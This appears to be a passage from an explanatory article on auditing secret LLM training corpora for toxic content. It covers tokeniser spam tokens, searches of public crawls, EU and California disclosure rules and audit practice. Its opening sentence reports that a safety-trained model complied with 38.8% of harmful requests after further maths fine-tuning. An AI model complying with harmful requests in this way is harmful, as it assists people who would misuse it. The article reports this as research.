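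Finally, a model's behaviour can change while its pretraining corpus stays the same. The model trained on unfiltered text complied with almost no harmful requests after safety training, but with 38.8% of them after further training on school mathematics.

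## What can be checked when the training corpus is secret?

Outsiders can't search the training data of GPT, Claude or Gemini, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish it. They can still look for traces of the data in a model's vocabulary, search public web text that probably overlaps with the secret corpus, and read the summaries that some laws now require. None of these methods gives a reliable count of toxic passages.

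### Spam in the vocabulary

A model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary, and some companies publish theirs so that programmers can count tokens. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters (strictly speaking, bytes) and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbours. Suppose the text contains "bet" four times, "get" twice and "best" once:

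1. The letters "e" and "t" stand next to each other six times, more than any other pair, so the program adds "et" to the vocabulary.
2. It counts again. The most common pair is now "b" and "et", with four occurrences, so it adds "bet".
3. Next would come "g" and "et", with two.

If the developer stops after two merges, the vocabulary has an entry for "bet" but not for "get". Anyone who sees the vocabulary can tell that "bet" was common in the text, even if the text is secret.

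The order of the merges contains more information. Many tokenisers come with an ordered list of their merges, according to *Train It and Forget It* (2025). *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used such lists to calculate which mixture of languages and code would have produced the merges in that order. It estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokeniser was not in English.

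Tokenisers usually don't merge text across spaces, so an English slogan such as "watch free videos" can't become one token. A Chinese slogan can, because Chinese has no spaces between words. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the vocabulary of GPT-4o, which OpenAI was still using for GPT-5 in August 2025. Of the vocabulary's roughly 1,660 Chinese tokens longer than two characters, the paper classed 219 as adult content and 459 as online gambling, together 40.9%.

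Many of the tokens look harmless. One means "green grass" but is also the name of a well-known pornographic app. The 12 labellers, all native speakers, therefore looked up unclear tokens on Google and classed a token as pornography or gambling if at least three of the first five results fell into that category.

The 40.9% is a share of long tokens. The polluted share of Chinese text is surely much lower, because the count leaves out tokens of one or two characters, which include most everyday Chinese words. Spam also produces long tokens easily because it repeats the same phrases exactly. On one Chinese news page in the public corpus mC4, the name of a lottery game appears 67 times around an ordinary article. Zhang and colleagues measured mC4's Chinese text directly and found that 2.14% of it was polluted in this way.

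They also tried to estimate amounts from the vocabulary alone. Tokens with low numbers entered the vocabulary early and tend to be more frequent, so they fitted a curve that predicts a token's frequency from its number. For mC4 this gave 3.13%, fairly close to the true figure. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress make up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data, but they acknowledge that they can't verify this.

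The paper's claim that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite word for "hello" seems mistaken. The two tokens have almost the same number (185,946 and 188,633), so the curve predicts almost the same frequency for both. But the team's formula also multiplies by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. The name probably takes up about 2.6 times as much text but occurs about as often as the greeting, which is still remarkable.

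The main weakness of this evidence is that developers may build a tokeniser from different text than they use to train the model. DeepSeek built its tokeniser from a separate 24 GB corpus. Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen started from an older OpenAI vocabulary, so some of their tokens reflect text that OpenAI chose.

GPT-4o's behaviour doesn't show whether the spam was in its pretraining data. When asked to repeat a token, it succeeded with 96% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54% of the polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the spam was in the pretraining data but not in the data for later training. The result would fit equally well if OpenAI had built the tokeniser from unfiltered text and then removed most of the spam before pretraining, because the polluted tokens would then hardly ever have appeared in the training data.

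A clean vocabulary is even weaker evidence. GPT-4's vocabulary contains none of the polluted tokens, which the team thinks may indicate a clean corpus. But Llama 3's vocabulary includes all of GPT-4's and, by the paper's percentages, has only about 100 long Chinese tokens, so GPT-4's has very few tokens in which a spam phrase could have appeared. The method is also of little use for finding insults, because a token for "idiot" shows only that the word was common, which we already knew.

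### Searching a public crawl instead

When a model produces suspicious text, an outsider can search public web text for the same words. Liu and colleagues describe this as the typical substitute for checking the training data. Xu and colleagues' index is convenient for this because anyone can search its 46 TB through a website.

Suppose a chatbot writes a 50-token tirade against bakers, and the index contains the same 50 tokens on three forum pages. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, unless the tirade consists of stock phrases. If each token were a free choice between two equally likely options, two writers would produce the same 50 tokens about once in a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) attempts.

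The model and the pages therefore probably have a common source, which may be one of the three pages, another copy that isn't in the index, or several near-copies of the kind that let models complete deleted passages. The text on the pages could also have come from the chatbot. Three of the crawls in the index date from early 2025, when the web already contained a lot of AI-generated text, so it is worth checking that the pages are older than the model.

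We can conclude much less if the search finds nothing. All of Common Crawl is about a petabyte, more than 20 times the size of the index. If Common Crawl had captured the tirade only once, the chance of finding it in the index would be under 5%. The odds are better for memorised text, which usually has many copies. But a company may have used its own crawler or licensed a private archive, and an exact search will miss a copy with one changed word.

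Searches could cover more of the public web. Xu and colleagues estimate that 1,500 machines could index all of Common Crawl in 19 hours. The index would still omit private sources, and it would include many pages that a developer's filters had removed.

Searching a stand-in corpus can also show what a company is at risk of training on. Xu and colleagues searched for 50-character strings from tests that developers use to compare models, and found up to 40% of SQuAD, a reading test, in web crawls. A developer that trains on those crawls without checking for the test may inflate its model's score. The same method could find widely copied abuse, but in either case it can't establish what a particular company trained on.

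### What the law requires companies to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the questions, which cover every stage of training:

| Subject | What the developer has to state |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion |
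| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own crawling | Names of crawlers, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
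| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |
| Illegal content | A general description of the measures used to remove it |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. Small companies can list fewer domains, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is less.

The template's last row comes closest to covering toxic text. It gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples of measures, and child sexual abuse material and terrorist content as examples of what to remove. But much toxic text is legal, so a developer doesn't have to say here whether it deleted pages containing swear words.

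The duty has applied since August 2, 2025 to models released on or after that date. Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office had no power to enforce the rules until August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an assessment of the summaries it had found. It reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which release. The summaries were also very hard to find, and some used phrases such as "may use", which don't make clear whether the company did anything at all.

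Later that month, the Commission used its new powers for the first time. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked more than 30 AI companies, including some that hadn't published the summary, how they comply with copyright rules.

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since grown to 80 summaries, and it lists another 46 models that AIAL thinks should have one. It includes OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated September 2. That summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which is typical of the large companies. The best grades went to small open projects such as Apertus, whose training data researchers can already search.

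Even a complete form can be uninformative. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal website, notes that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters all fall into the top band for training-data size. Training on FineWeb alone, which has 15 trillion tokens, would put a model in that band.

California has required a similar summary since January 1, 2026. Its law does cover cleaning and filtering, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds the first disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. xAI has challenged the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court rejected the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing.

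### Why a list of domains isn't enough

Suppose a developer crawls a million domains and lists the largest 100,000, as the template requires. A small forum known for harassment could easily be among the 900,000 unlisted domains. If the forum is on the list, we know some of its text reached the training data, but not which threads, or how many copies of each. A domain's name can also be misleading, as with the soundproofing website that explained how to hide vomiting.

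The list covers only the developer's own crawling, so a company that relies on Common Crawl can name the dataset and leave out the domains. The date of the Common Crawl release would be more useful than most of what companies now publish, because anyone could then search that release. But the release is unfiltered, and the developer may have discarded nearly all of its pages, as Dolma 3's developer did.

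The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. A company could go further and let outsiders submit a phrase and receive only the number of matches in the corpus. This would reveal little of the text, and outsiders could use the counts to answer many questions that they can't answer from a list of domains.

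Orr argues that even detailed lists of contents wouldn't make companies accountable, because the lists don't explain why a developer included or removed something. This is a fair objection if the aim is to contest those decisions. But access to the corpus text would be enough to find out whether it contains a particular passage.

### What an audit should publish

A company can search its own corpus and publish the results without releasing the text. Outsiders can make sense of the results only if the company states which version of the corpus it searched, the exact pattern it used, whether capitals and word boundaries mattered, and whether it counted matches or pages. The company also needs to have people read a random sample.

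For example, an audit might report that a list of insults produced 40,000 matches on 10 million pages, and that two people read 200 random matches and judged 58 to be abusive. Precision is then 29%, with a plausible range of 23% to 36%, so roughly 9,300 to 14,200 of the matches are abusive. Without the sample, readers would know only the total number of matches. Someone independent of the company should draw the sample, since readers can't check it themselves.

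Zhang and colleagues' study of Chinese tokens follows much of this practice. It opens with a content warning, gives counts for each category and publishes the labelling instructions. The team also masked one character of the actress's name for privacy, but printed the full name in Roman letters next to it, so readers can still identify her.

An audit can mask slurs in its text and put the full word list in a separate file so that others can repeat the search. It should withhold usernames, phone numbers and the addresses of abusive sites. Long quotations from harassing posts can identify the victim even without names, because a reader can paste them into a search engine. Hashing phone numbers doesn't protect them either. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look for matches.

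Auditors who come across what may be child sexual abuse material should report its location to the competent authority. They shouldn't open links to check it, save copies or add it to their sample, and they should publish at most the fact that they made a report.
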